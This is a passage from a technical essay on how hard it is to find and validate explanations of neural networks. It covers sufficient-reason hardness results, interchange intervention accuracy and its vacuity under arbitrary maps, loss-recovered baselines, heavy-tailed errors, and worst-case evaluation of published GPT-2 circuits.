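A gap makes it easy to check a reason, but not to find one. Listing all n features always gives a sufficient reason, which is at most n times as long as the smallest non-empty one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of n<sup>1−α</sup> of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1, even with a gap in the probability. With a million features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000, compared with at most a million for listing every feature.

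The idea of the proof is easiest to see if we replace the features outside S with zeros instead of coin tosses. Take a logical formula with 100 variables and add a million extra features. The model outputs 1 if the first 100 features make the formula true, or if all 1,000,100 features are 1. We want to explain its output when every feature is 1.

If we keep the features in S and set the rest to zero, the resulting input is 1 on S and 0 everywhere else. If some assignment makes the formula true, keeping the variables it sets to 1 is enough to keep the output at 1, so there is a reason with at most 100 features. If no assignment makes the formula true, the output stays 1 only when S contains every feature, so the only reason has 1,000,100 features. An algorithm that found reasons up to 1,000 times longer than necessary could therefore distinguish the two cases and determine whether the formula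 can be true.

In the version with coin tosses, some features outside S will come up as 1. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each variable several copies and treat it as 1 only if all its copies are 1. With ten copies of each of 100 variables, the probability that at least one variable outside S comes out as 1 is at most 100/1,024, so a reason with δ = 0.9 still exists when some assignment makes the formula true. When no assignment does, any set that leaves out a few dozen of the extra features almost never produces a 1. Accepting a much lower probability therefore doesn't let the algorithm avoid the difficulty.

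*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) contains a similar result for replacement values that come from a data set. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm achieves a bounded approximation to the smallest reason for neural networks or tree ensembles, even if the data set has only a single all-zero entry. In that case, one run of the model is enough to check any candidate exactly, so the difficulty comes entirely from the search.

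### Decision trees with a tolerance

For decision trees, the one easy case is finding a locally minimal reason, and a tolerance makes this hard too. A reason is locally minimal if none of its proper subsets is also sufficient with probability δ. With δ = 1, the simple algorithm from earlier finds one in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every tree, input and δ, unless P = NP.

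They show how that algorithm goes wrong with a tree on three features. It outputs 0 when exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. For the input 111 the output is 1, and the probability that it stays 1 depends on how many features we fix:

| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

Suppose δ is 5/8. The algorithm starts with all three features, but dropping any one lowers the probability to 1/2, so it returns all three, even though the empty set also meets the threshold. With a tolerance, adding a feature to a sufficient reason can make it insufficient, so the fact that no single feature can be removed no longer implies that no group of features can be.

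This theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm that finds locally minimal reasons for δ = 0.9 only. For the smallest reason, however, Arenas and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for every fixed δ. Approximating the smallest reason is also hard for Boolean circuits, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends that result to decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

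Explanations are still easy to find for some kinds of tree. Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding locally minimal reasons in monotone trees, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a yes into a no. They also find the smallest reasons efficiently when each subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, they translate the problem into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. They report that this works on practical instances, even though no solver is fast on every formula.

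### Two ways around the hardness

The results for trees and networks don't settle how hard it is to find the smallest reason for a linear classifier's output. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that this is easy if the probability threshold may differ slightly from δ.

We can find it by ranking the features by how much each one's actual value supports the decision, compared with its opposite value. No set of k features is better than the top k. Suppose a set contains feature A but not feature B, although B supports the decision more. Replacing A with B fixes B and leaves A free. If the coin toss gives the free feature its actual value, the total is the same as before the swap. If it gives the opposite value, the total favours the decision at least as much as before. The swap therefore never lowers the probability that the decision stays the same.

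This leaves only n + 1 sets to check, from the empty set to the full list, and sampling can estimate the probability for each. With enough samples, the first set whose estimate is close enough to δ is almost certainly no larger than the smallest true reason and has a probability at most a few percentage points below δ. Allowing this shortfall is important because computing the probability exactly means counting completions, which is #P-complete for linear classifiers.

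Arenas and colleagues describe another way around this difficulty, due to Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), whose efficient algorithms succeed only with a certain probability. The reasons these algorithms find are short compared with the model's average reason length, but not necessarily compared with the shortest reason for the given input.

An average standard avoids the difficulty in the proof by Wäldchen and colleagues, because that difficulty depends on one very unusual input. In the version with 100 variables and ten copies of each, a random input almost always has a zero among the copies of any given variable, and more than 90% of inputs amount to setting every variable to 0. If the formula is false at that setting, which is easy to check, the model outputs 0 on more than 90% of inputs, and the empty set is a reason with δ = 0.9 for all of them. Only rare inputs, such as the one that is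 all ones, have an explanation that would show whether the formula can be true, and an algorithm can fail on these while still doing well on average.

### Circuits inside a network

Finding a causal explanation involves a similar search. To explain a behaviour by a circuit, a researcher looks for a small part of the network that still produces the behaviour when the rest is switched off or receives values from other inputs. Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in their XOR network because it had so few neurons, but a network with 1,000 components has 2<sup>1000</sup> subsets. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, though, as the ranking method for linear classifiers shows.

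The hardness proof for sufficient reasons applies directly to one kind of circuit search. Suppose each neuron in a network's first layer copies one input feature, and we want the fewest first-layer neurons that preserve the output on a given input when we set the others to zero. Zeroing a neuron has the same effect as zeroing its feature, so the smallest set of neurons corresponds to the smallest sufficient reason. In the example with a million extra features, this set has either at most 100 neurons or all 1,000,100, and no efficient algorithm can always tell which, unless P = NP. If we instead set the other neurons to random values, the theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues applies, so the search stays hard even if we accept a circuit that is far from the smallest and sometimes changes the output.

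This argument doesn't show how hard it is to search all layers at once, because the larger search has more possible answers, and some may be easier to find.

Checking a circuit is different, because a tolerance makes it much easier. Suppose one part of a network computes a logical formula and the network outputs the result. A circuit that leaves this part out and always outputs 0 agrees with the network on every input exactly when the formula is never true. Confirming exact faithfulness is therefore as hard as proving that a formula is never true. But confirming that the average error on D is below, say, 5% takes only a sample of inputs from D, as long as the true error isn't too close to 5%.

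### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems are about the worst case in a class of models. NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some networks in the class. The networks in the proofs are built only to encode logical formulas. In the 2019 version of their paper, Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their result doesn't make the task impossible in practice, since people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. But they take it as strong evidence that anything better than a heuristic requires further restrictions on the problem.

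The theorems also don't show that any one network is hard to explain. For a fixed network and a fixed input, the smallest sufficient reason is a fixed list of features, and a program that prints the list runs almost instantly. Hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of models and inputs. Someone could probably build a family of transformers that contain ever larger formulas, but that wouldn't show that training on text produces anything similar.

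A fixed explanation budget also makes the search easier. In the proofs, the number of features in the shortest reason has to grow with the formula, but a readable reason has only a few features. For any fixed budget k, the number of sets to check grows only like n<sup>k</sup>, so the search takes polynomial time. With 100 features, there are about 167,000 sets of at most three, and checking each with 11,000 runs takes 1.8 billion runs, which is feasible for a small model. The search can still be too slow for a large language model, because a prompt of 2,000 tokens has about 1.3 billion sets of three tokens and each check would need thousands of runs.

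In practice, researchers rely on heuristics. Wäldchen and colleagues say that theirs approximated small relevant sets better than widely used comparable methods on several image classification tasks. When a heuristic finds an explanation, sampling can confirm that it is faithful to within the tolerance. A failed search is much harder to interpret. If nobody finds a short circuit for some behaviour of a transformer, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. We can't infer which from worst-case hardness, and nobody has proved that the networks people actually train are either easy or hard to explain.

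## Interchange intervention accuracy as the standard of faithfulness

A causal explanation of a network specifies an algorithm and the part of the network that holds each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers often test the explanation by swapping internal values between inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This standard tolerates errors, so a theorem based on it doesn't have to require exact agreement. But the score depends on which swaps the researcher samples, and even more on how freely they can choose which part of the network holds each variable.

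### Swapping one value

An interchange intervention on a variable V needs two inputs, a base x and a source x′:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold V.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones and let the later layers run as usual.
3. Run the algorithm on the base with V set to the value it has on the source.
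4. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA as the share of all ordered pairs of inputs on which the outputs match:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{x,x'}\big[\,f_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)=g_{V\leftarrow x'}(x)\,\big]$$

The subscript V ← x′ means that V takes its value from the source. There are usually too many pairs to try every one, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

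Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes a conjunction, outputting "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2$$

and it outputs "true" when h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm copies x<sub>1</sub> into a variable V<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> into V<sub>2</sub>, then outputs "true" if both are 1. The claim is that h<sub>1</sub> holds V<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> holds V<sub>2</sub>.

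Suppose we swap V<sub>1</sub>. The algorithm then outputs "true" on four of the 16 ordered pairs:

| Source | Base | h<sub>1</sub> from source + h<sub>2</sub> from base | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | false |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | true |

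The network disagrees with the algorithm on the first three. It agrees on the other 12 pairs, where both output "false". Swapping V<sub>2</sub> also gives three disagreements, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail and the IIA is 81.25%. Four of the six failures are exact ties at the threshold. If ties counted as "true", the score would be 93.75%.

Even 81.25% makes the explanation look better than it is. The algorithm outputs "true" on only 8 of the 32 swaps, and the network matches it on two of those. In both, the source and the base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. A network that always output "false" would score 75%.

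The failures also involve internal states that never arise in normal use, since no input gives h<sub>1</sub> = 0.45 and h<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 together. Such states are included deliberately, because a causal explanation has to hold under interventions too. Geiger and colleagues then train the network to give the algorithm's output after a swap. A single training update raises the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four inputs, so IIA can distinguish two networks that behave identically.

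### Which swaps count

The IIA is 81.25% when all pairs of inputs are equally likely. If x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are each independently 1 with probability p, the share of swaps that fail is p²(1 − p²). This share is 18.75% when p is 1/2 but only about 1% when p is 0.1, so the same explanation of the same network then has an IIA of about 99%.

Even a plainly wrong explanation can have an IIA this high. The earlier function outputs 1 on a single 20-bit string s, and the algorithm checks the first ten bits and the last ten bits separately. Suppose a researcher claims that the first check happens in a neuron that has no effect on the output. If all strings are equally likely, the algorithm and the network each output 1 on about one swap in a million. They therefore disagree on at most two swaps in a million, and the IIA is at least 99.9998%. If each half of the input instead matches s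 half the time, they disagree on a quarter of swaps and the IIA falls to 75%.

Researchers therefore choose inputs that make the variables vary. Sutter and colleagues study networks that check whether lists of random numbers are equal. Two such lists would almost never be equal by chance, so the researchers generate inputs in which each pair is equal half the time. This makes the test more informative, but the score no longer estimates how often the explanation would be right on the inputs the network receives in use.

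### What a theorem could prove with IIA

A non-existence theorem based on IIA must specify which alignment maps are allowed, as well as the budget k, the tolerance ε and the distribution of swaps. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which belong to V. To swap V, we apply φ to the activations of both runs, exchange the coordinates that belong to V, apply the inverse of φ to turn the coordinates back into activations, and run the remaining layers.

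If φ leaves the activations unchanged, V has to be encoded in particular neurons, as in the conjunction example. If φ is a rotation, V can be encoded along any direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. A non-linear φ allows V to be encoded in more complicated ways.

With Φ as the set of allowed maps, the theorem would be

$$\text{for every } g\in I_k \text{ and every } \varphi\in\Phi:\quad \mathrm{IIA}(f,g,\varphi)<1-\varepsilon$$

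Allowing more maps, like raising the tolerance, can let more explanations pass but never fewer, so an impossibility theorem that holds for rotations may fail for a larger set of maps.

### A map that contains the answers

The earlier vacuity result of Sutter and colleagues, their Theorem 1, covers the extreme case, in which Φ contains every invertible map and every algorithm for the task can reach an IIA of 100%. Its five assumptions are:

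1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

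They prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third could fail for language models with very large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

The conjunction network illustrates the proof. We number the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and let φ send their activations to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Each coordinate alone now identifies the input. Let the first coordinate belong to V<sub>1</sub>. Swapping V<sub>1</sub> from input 2 into input 3 gives the point (2, 3), which no ordinary run produces, so we can choose which activations the inverse of φ returns there. The algorithm outputs "true" after this swap, so we pick activations that add up to more than 1, such as (0.6, 0.6). We can choose suitable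 activations for all 12 mixed points like this one, which raises the IIA for V<sub>1</sub> to 100% without changing the network's weights.

The same trick works for a different algorithm. Suppose V records whether x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are equal, and the algorithm outputs "true" if V is true and x<sub>1</sub> is 1. This also computes the conjunction. If we swap V from (0, 0) into (1, 0), this algorithm predicts "true", while the first predicts "false" for the corresponding swap of V<sub>1</sub>. With a different set of 12 choices, this algorithm also has an IIA of 100%. The map determines the answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

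With unrestricted maps, any algorithm that gives the right outputs and fits inside the network can therefore meet a threshold of 100%, so the causal part of the standard excludes nothing. A non-existence theorem could still hold if no algorithm within the budget reproduces the network's outputs, but comparing outputs would already show that.

### Matching an algorithm to a random network

The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find good maps, using distributed alignment search. This method adjusts φ by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They then measured IIA on swaps not used in training. For non-linear maps, they used small neural networks that can run in reverse.

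Their main test was the hierarchical equality task. The input is four lists of four numbers, and the answer is "true" if the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. They trained a small network with three layers of 16 neurons until it was more than 99% accurate. One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. Another checks only the first pair as a separate step.

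Rotations gave both algorithms a substantially lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network stores these variables. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most complex maps even achieved over 80% IIA on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, but their activations still contained the input. The maps can't have memorised the answers, because the test used new random numbers, so they were probably doing much of the comparing themselves.

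The second test used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The task was indirect object identification, completing a sentence like "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to" with the right name. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. It matched the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters less accurately.

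These results also cover networks that fail the task, whereas the theorem assumes that the network solves it. A network that fails can still have perfect IIA because a random swap almost never pairs an input with itself. Any other swap gives the inverse map a combination of activations that no ordinary run produces, and the map can then correct the answer. IIA therefore doesn't test whether the algorithm predicts what the network does without intervention, so a theorem's standard should require that separately.

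### Why restricting the map lets explanations fail

A rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable numbers. It can't store the answers to the 1.28 million swaps that Sutter and colleagues used for training, and it can't check whether two lists are equal. So if interchange intervention accuracy is high under a rotation, the network probably did most of the computing, rather than the rotation.

They confirmed that rotations can tell algorithms apart by training networks with a known internal structure. The task was to decide whether A and B are both true or B and C are both true, where A, B and C are each an equality between two lists. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether that and B are both true. They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested both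 algorithms on both networks at the layer they had trained:

| Network trained to use | IIA of the true algorithm, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, rotation | IIA of either, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" or "B and C" | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| B and "A or C" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

At a tolerance of 10%, the test rejects the wrong algorithm in both networks when it uses rotations but accepts it when it uses non-linear maps. At 40%, it would accept the wrong algorithm even with rotations.

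But a network may hold a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. A test limited to linear maps may therefore reject a correct explanation, while one with unrestricted maps accepts nearly anything. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. Rotations can also lead the test to accept a wrong explanation, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

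Counting the map's length towards the explanation budget would exclude maps that are long tables of answers, but not a map that runs the algorithm itself. Given access to the network, a short program can search for the input that produced some activations, run the algorithm on it, and search for other activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. This program needs to be only slightly longer than the algorithm, which is short by assumption. The searches could take an extremely long time, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The limit therefore has to apply to the map's running time or to the kind of computation it may do, as linearity does.

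### Few inputs make a match easier

With n inputs, each variable has n² − n swaps between different inputs. The four inputs of the conjunction required 12 choices, but a thousand inputs would require 999,000. A map of fixed size can therefore match an arbitrary algorithm only if there are few enough swaps.

Sutter and colleagues saw this with a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first list of numbers into a variable. The algorithm's IIA on new swaps was about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. When they trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, the IIA on those same swaps was over 99%. With 1.28 million training swaps, the IIA never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. They suggest that the map was too small to fit the complicated function the proof requires.

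A small sample can also make it easier to find a rotation with high IIA. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the activations for 100 prompts will typically be linearly independent. For any yes/no label on those prompts, some direction then separates the yes prompts from the no prompts perfectly, even if the label plays no role in the network's computation. A high IIA also requires that swapping along that direction change the output correctly, which the separation doesn't guarantee.

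Testing on different kinds of inputs is stricter than testing on new examples of the same kind. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names that had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, they could no longer match the algorithm to a random model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably high. Changing the input distribution therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which is what restricting the map is meant to do. This does not always work, because random networks in the equality task scored over 80% on numbers that were not in the map's training data.

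### How errors add up across steps

IIA compares only final outputs, so it may miss a wrong intermediate step. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, make this criticism and propose a definition that also checks the steps. It splits the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. An explanation is ε-accurate if it meets four conditions, each with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs from a distribution D:

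| What has to match | Testing one step by itself | Testing all steps up to a point |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediate value, after translation into symbols | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's final output, after inserting the explanation's value | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

These conditions are easy to check by sampling. If none of 1,000 random inputs violates a condition, the true violation rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

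The right-hand column is necessary because small errors accumulate. Suppose each step of the explanation, given the correct value from the step before, gives the wrong value on at most a share ε of inputs. If no step errs on an input, the explanation matches the network all the way through. In the worst case, the steps err on different inputs, so for n steps

$$\Pr[\text{all } n \text{ steps match}]\;\ge\;1-n\varepsilon$$

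With an error of 2% per step, this gives:

| Number of steps | Guaranteed agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 60% | 67% |
| 50 | 0% | 36% |

The true figure for 20 steps could also be 98%, if every step errs on the same inputs. Errors can also cancel out, so the final answer may be right on more inputs than those where every step is right. Guaranteeing 95% agreement over 20 steps requires each step to be wrong on at most 0.25% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues likewise note that bounds derived from single steps become meaningless when there are enough steps.

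If the test looks only at final outputs, checking one part at a time may guarantee nothing. Suppose a network stores its yes/no answer in three places and outputs the majority, and consider an explanation in which the first two copies have no effect. Swapping either copy alone never changes the output, so the explanation's IIA is 100% for each. But swapping both together makes the network output the source's answer, so if yes and no are equally common, the explanation fails on half of these joint swaps. Sutter and colleagues avoid this problem in their equality experiments by swapping both variables at once in a third of cases.

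Palumbo and colleagues apply their conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They conclude that its first block parses the clauses and its second block tries possible values of the variables. They also revisit a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. The original analysis gave evidence for individual steps but not for how their errors combine.

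The four conditions don't limit how complicated the translations may be, so the construction of Sutter and colleagues works against them too. If different inputs always produce different activations, the first translation can recover the input from the activations and return whatever symbol the explanation predicts. The second can return any activations that lead to the right output. An explanation with the right final outputs then meets all four conditions with zero error, even if its intermediate steps are unrelated to the network's.

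### Defining a valid interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that mechanistic interpretability lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. They call an algorithm an η-faithful interpretation if it is a causal abstraction of one of the network's circuits and its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of a stated task. This definition fixes a tolerance and a set of inputs but not a budget, and they note that a circuit counts as an interpretation of itself.

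They leave the set of allowed alignment maps as a parameter and describe its extremes. If only one map is allowed and the interpretation is the circuit itself, that circuit is its only implementation. If every map is allowed, any circuit for the task implements an interpretation that treats the whole network as a single step. They cite Sutter and colleagues for the finding that unrestricted maps have the same effect more generally.

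Sun and Toneva also propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations are about as similar to the other network's as to the original's. They tried this on 600 transformers, built from six hand-written algorithms, that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the numbers, but 0.01 between those and the two that count them. The test compares activations using linear maps, so it also depends on a restriction that someone has to choose.

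## Loss recovered and the errors an average hides

Interchange intervention accuracy compares a network with a proposed algorithm, but nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers often start instead with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions in a layer's activation space and approximates the activations on each token as a sum of a few of them. They then try to interpret each direction, or feature, so that the few active features explain what the layer represents.

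To check an explanation based on an autoencoder, researchers replace the model's real activations with the autoencoder's approximation and run the rest of the model as usual. The explanation scores well if the model still predicts text almost as well as before. The standard score, loss recovered, compares the average loss after this replacement with a baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether an impossibility theorem holds, and the average can hide large errors on a few inputs.

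### The baseline sets the score

A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define loss recovered as

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{splice}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here L<sub>model</sub> is the model's average loss on a body of text, L<sub>splice</sub> is its loss when the autoencoder's output replaces the activations, and L<sub>zero</sub> is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

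Suppose the loss is 3.00 originally, 3.18 after splicing and 12.00 after zeroing. The autoencoder adds 0.18 to the loss and zeroing adds 9.00, so the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss. With a milder baseline, such as replacing the activations with their average over many texts, the loss might rise only to 6.00. The same autoencoder would then recover 94%.

With this layer zeroed, the model's loss is 12.00, which is worse than the loss from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens (ln 50,000, or about 10.8). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that even very poor explanations of the residual stream can score highly when zeroing is the baseline. Their autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of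 its computing power. They consider the 10% figure a more natural measure.

An impossibility theorem might state that no explanation within the budget recovers more than 95% of the loss. This is equivalent to

$$L_{\text{splice}}-L_{\text{model}}\;\ge\;0.05\,(L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}})\quad\text{for every explanation}$$

The theorem implies that every explanation adds at least 0.45 to the loss if the baseline is L<sub>zero</sub> (12.00), but only at least 0.15 if the baseline is 6.00. The autoencoder that adds 0.18 refutes the first bound but is consistent with the second.

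The baseline also varies from one part of a model to another. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that replacing the whole residual stream with its average harms predictions far more than replacing the output of a single attention layer or MLP, which usually adds only a small part of the stream. A score of 98% for the stream can therefore mean a much larger increase in loss than 98% for an MLP. Lieberum and colleagues evaluate their more than 400 autoencoders mainly by the raw increase in loss, which needs no baseline.

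### Gains and losses can cancel

Even the raw increase in loss isn't an average error of the kind defined at the start, because it can be negative on some tokens. Let P be the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q the probabilities after splicing. If the next token is y, the loss increases by ln P(y) − ln Q(y), which is negative whenever the spliced model gives y a higher probability than the original did.

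Suppose there are two possible next tokens. On one input, the original model gives 20% to the token that follows and the spliced model gives it 80%. On another, the percentages are reversed. The loss changes by −1.39 on the first input and +1.39 on the second, so the average increase is zero and loss recovered is 100%, even though the two models' predictions differ greatly on both inputs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by averaging over the original model's own predictions instead of using the token that actually followed:

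$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. In the example, it is 0.83 both times. It is also the better measure of faithfulness, because an explanation of a model should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

### The same average from different errors

Even without cancellation, very different explanations can have the same average loss increase of 0.18. If the loss rises by 0.18 on every token, each correct token gets about 16% less probability than before, for example 50% instead of 60%. If the loss rises by 18 on 1% of tokens and doesn't change on the rest, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 66 million on that 1%. Loss recovered is 98% in both cases if the baseline is 12.00.

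When no error is negative, the average limits how common large errors can be. The share of inputs with an error of at least t is at most the average error divided by t (Markov's inequality). With an average of 0.18, at most 18% of tokens can have an error of 1 or more, and at most 1% can have an error of 18 or more. The example with errors of 18 reaches this limit, so no stronger guarantee follows from the average alone.

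How common large errors really are depends on the tail of the distribution. Errors have a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every λ > 0,

$$e^{\lambda t}\,\Pr[\text{error}>t]\ \text{ is unbounded as } t \text{ grows}$$

Take two distributions with an average error of 0.01. In the first, errors are exponential, so the chance of an error above t is e<sup>−100t</sup>. In the second, they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5. No error is below 1/300, and the chance of an error above any larger t is

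$$\Pr[\text{error}>t]=\left(\frac{1}{300\,t}\right)^{1.5}$$

| Size of error | Chance of a larger one, exponential | Chance of a larger one, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 164 |
| 1 | about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> | 1 in 5,200 |
| 10 | less than 10<sup>−434</sup> | 1 in 164,000 |

Over a million tokens, the Pareto explanation makes about 190 errors above 1, while the exponential one will almost certainly make none. Someone who looks only briefly at typical tokens might still prefer the Pareto explanation, because errors slightly above the average are more common in the exponential case.

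The average is also harder to measure when the tail is heavy. In the exponential case, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the average over 10,000 random tokens is typically within about 1% of the true value. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes 100 times as many tokens. The Pareto distribution has infinite variance, so the usual formula for error bars doesn't apply. Among n tokens, the largest error is typically around n<sup>2/3</sup>/300, which moves the sample average by about n<sup>−1/3</sup>/300. Precision therefore improves only with the cube root of n, and making the estimate ten times as precise takes 1,000 times as many tokens.

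The estimates also tend to be too low. A sample of 1,000 tokens has an 82% chance of containing no error above 1, although such errors contribute about 6% of the true average. About one sample in 160 contains an error above 10, which raises the sample average by at least 0.01, as much as the true average itself. In large samples, the estimate is below the true value about two times out of three. An explanation whose average error is slightly above the tolerance can therefore appear to meet it.

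### The worst inputs for known circuits

Most tests of circuits report an average, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the whole distribution of errors for three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One of these performs indirect object identification, and the other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third circuit is in a small attention-only model and predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation will describe next.

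They kept each circuit's activations and replaced everything outside it with values from a second input. Pairing 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs gave a million tests for each circuit. They then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and the circuit:

| KL divergence | Indirect object | Later year | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
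| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 3.77 | 6.66 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| 99.99th percentile | 12.25 | 4.91 | 10.58 |
| Largest | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

The averages are already high. At a divergence of 5.15, the circuit gives a token sampled from the model's predictions about 170 times less probability, on geometric average, than the model does. Some of this divergence may come from how the inputs were paired. In the original indirect-object data, the two inputs in a pair differed only in the names, while here the object and the place could differ too.

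The worst inputs for the indirect object circuit often involve a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. A plausible explanation is that other parts of GPT-2 contribute in romantic sentences but stay inactive in ordinary ones. The data set contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do even worse on others. For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst cases use the same replacement input, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit then tends to predict "file" even when the original function has no such parameter.

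The worst cases for the later-year circuit are much milder. They pair a late year, such as one ending in 94, with a replacement ending in 01, so few completions are valid for the original year but almost all are valid for the replacement. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top prediction matches the model's.

Percentiles like these are easier to estimate reliably than averages. If we test 59 random inputs, the chance that all 59 errors fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, which is less than 5%. The largest of the 59 errors is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution looks like. Bounding the 99.99th percentile the same way takes about 30,000 inputs. To get tighter bounds, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a value slightly below the largest, which takes 1,049 inputs for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence.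 This method can't bound the largest error over all possible inputs, however many random inputs we test.

### Where autoencoders make their errors

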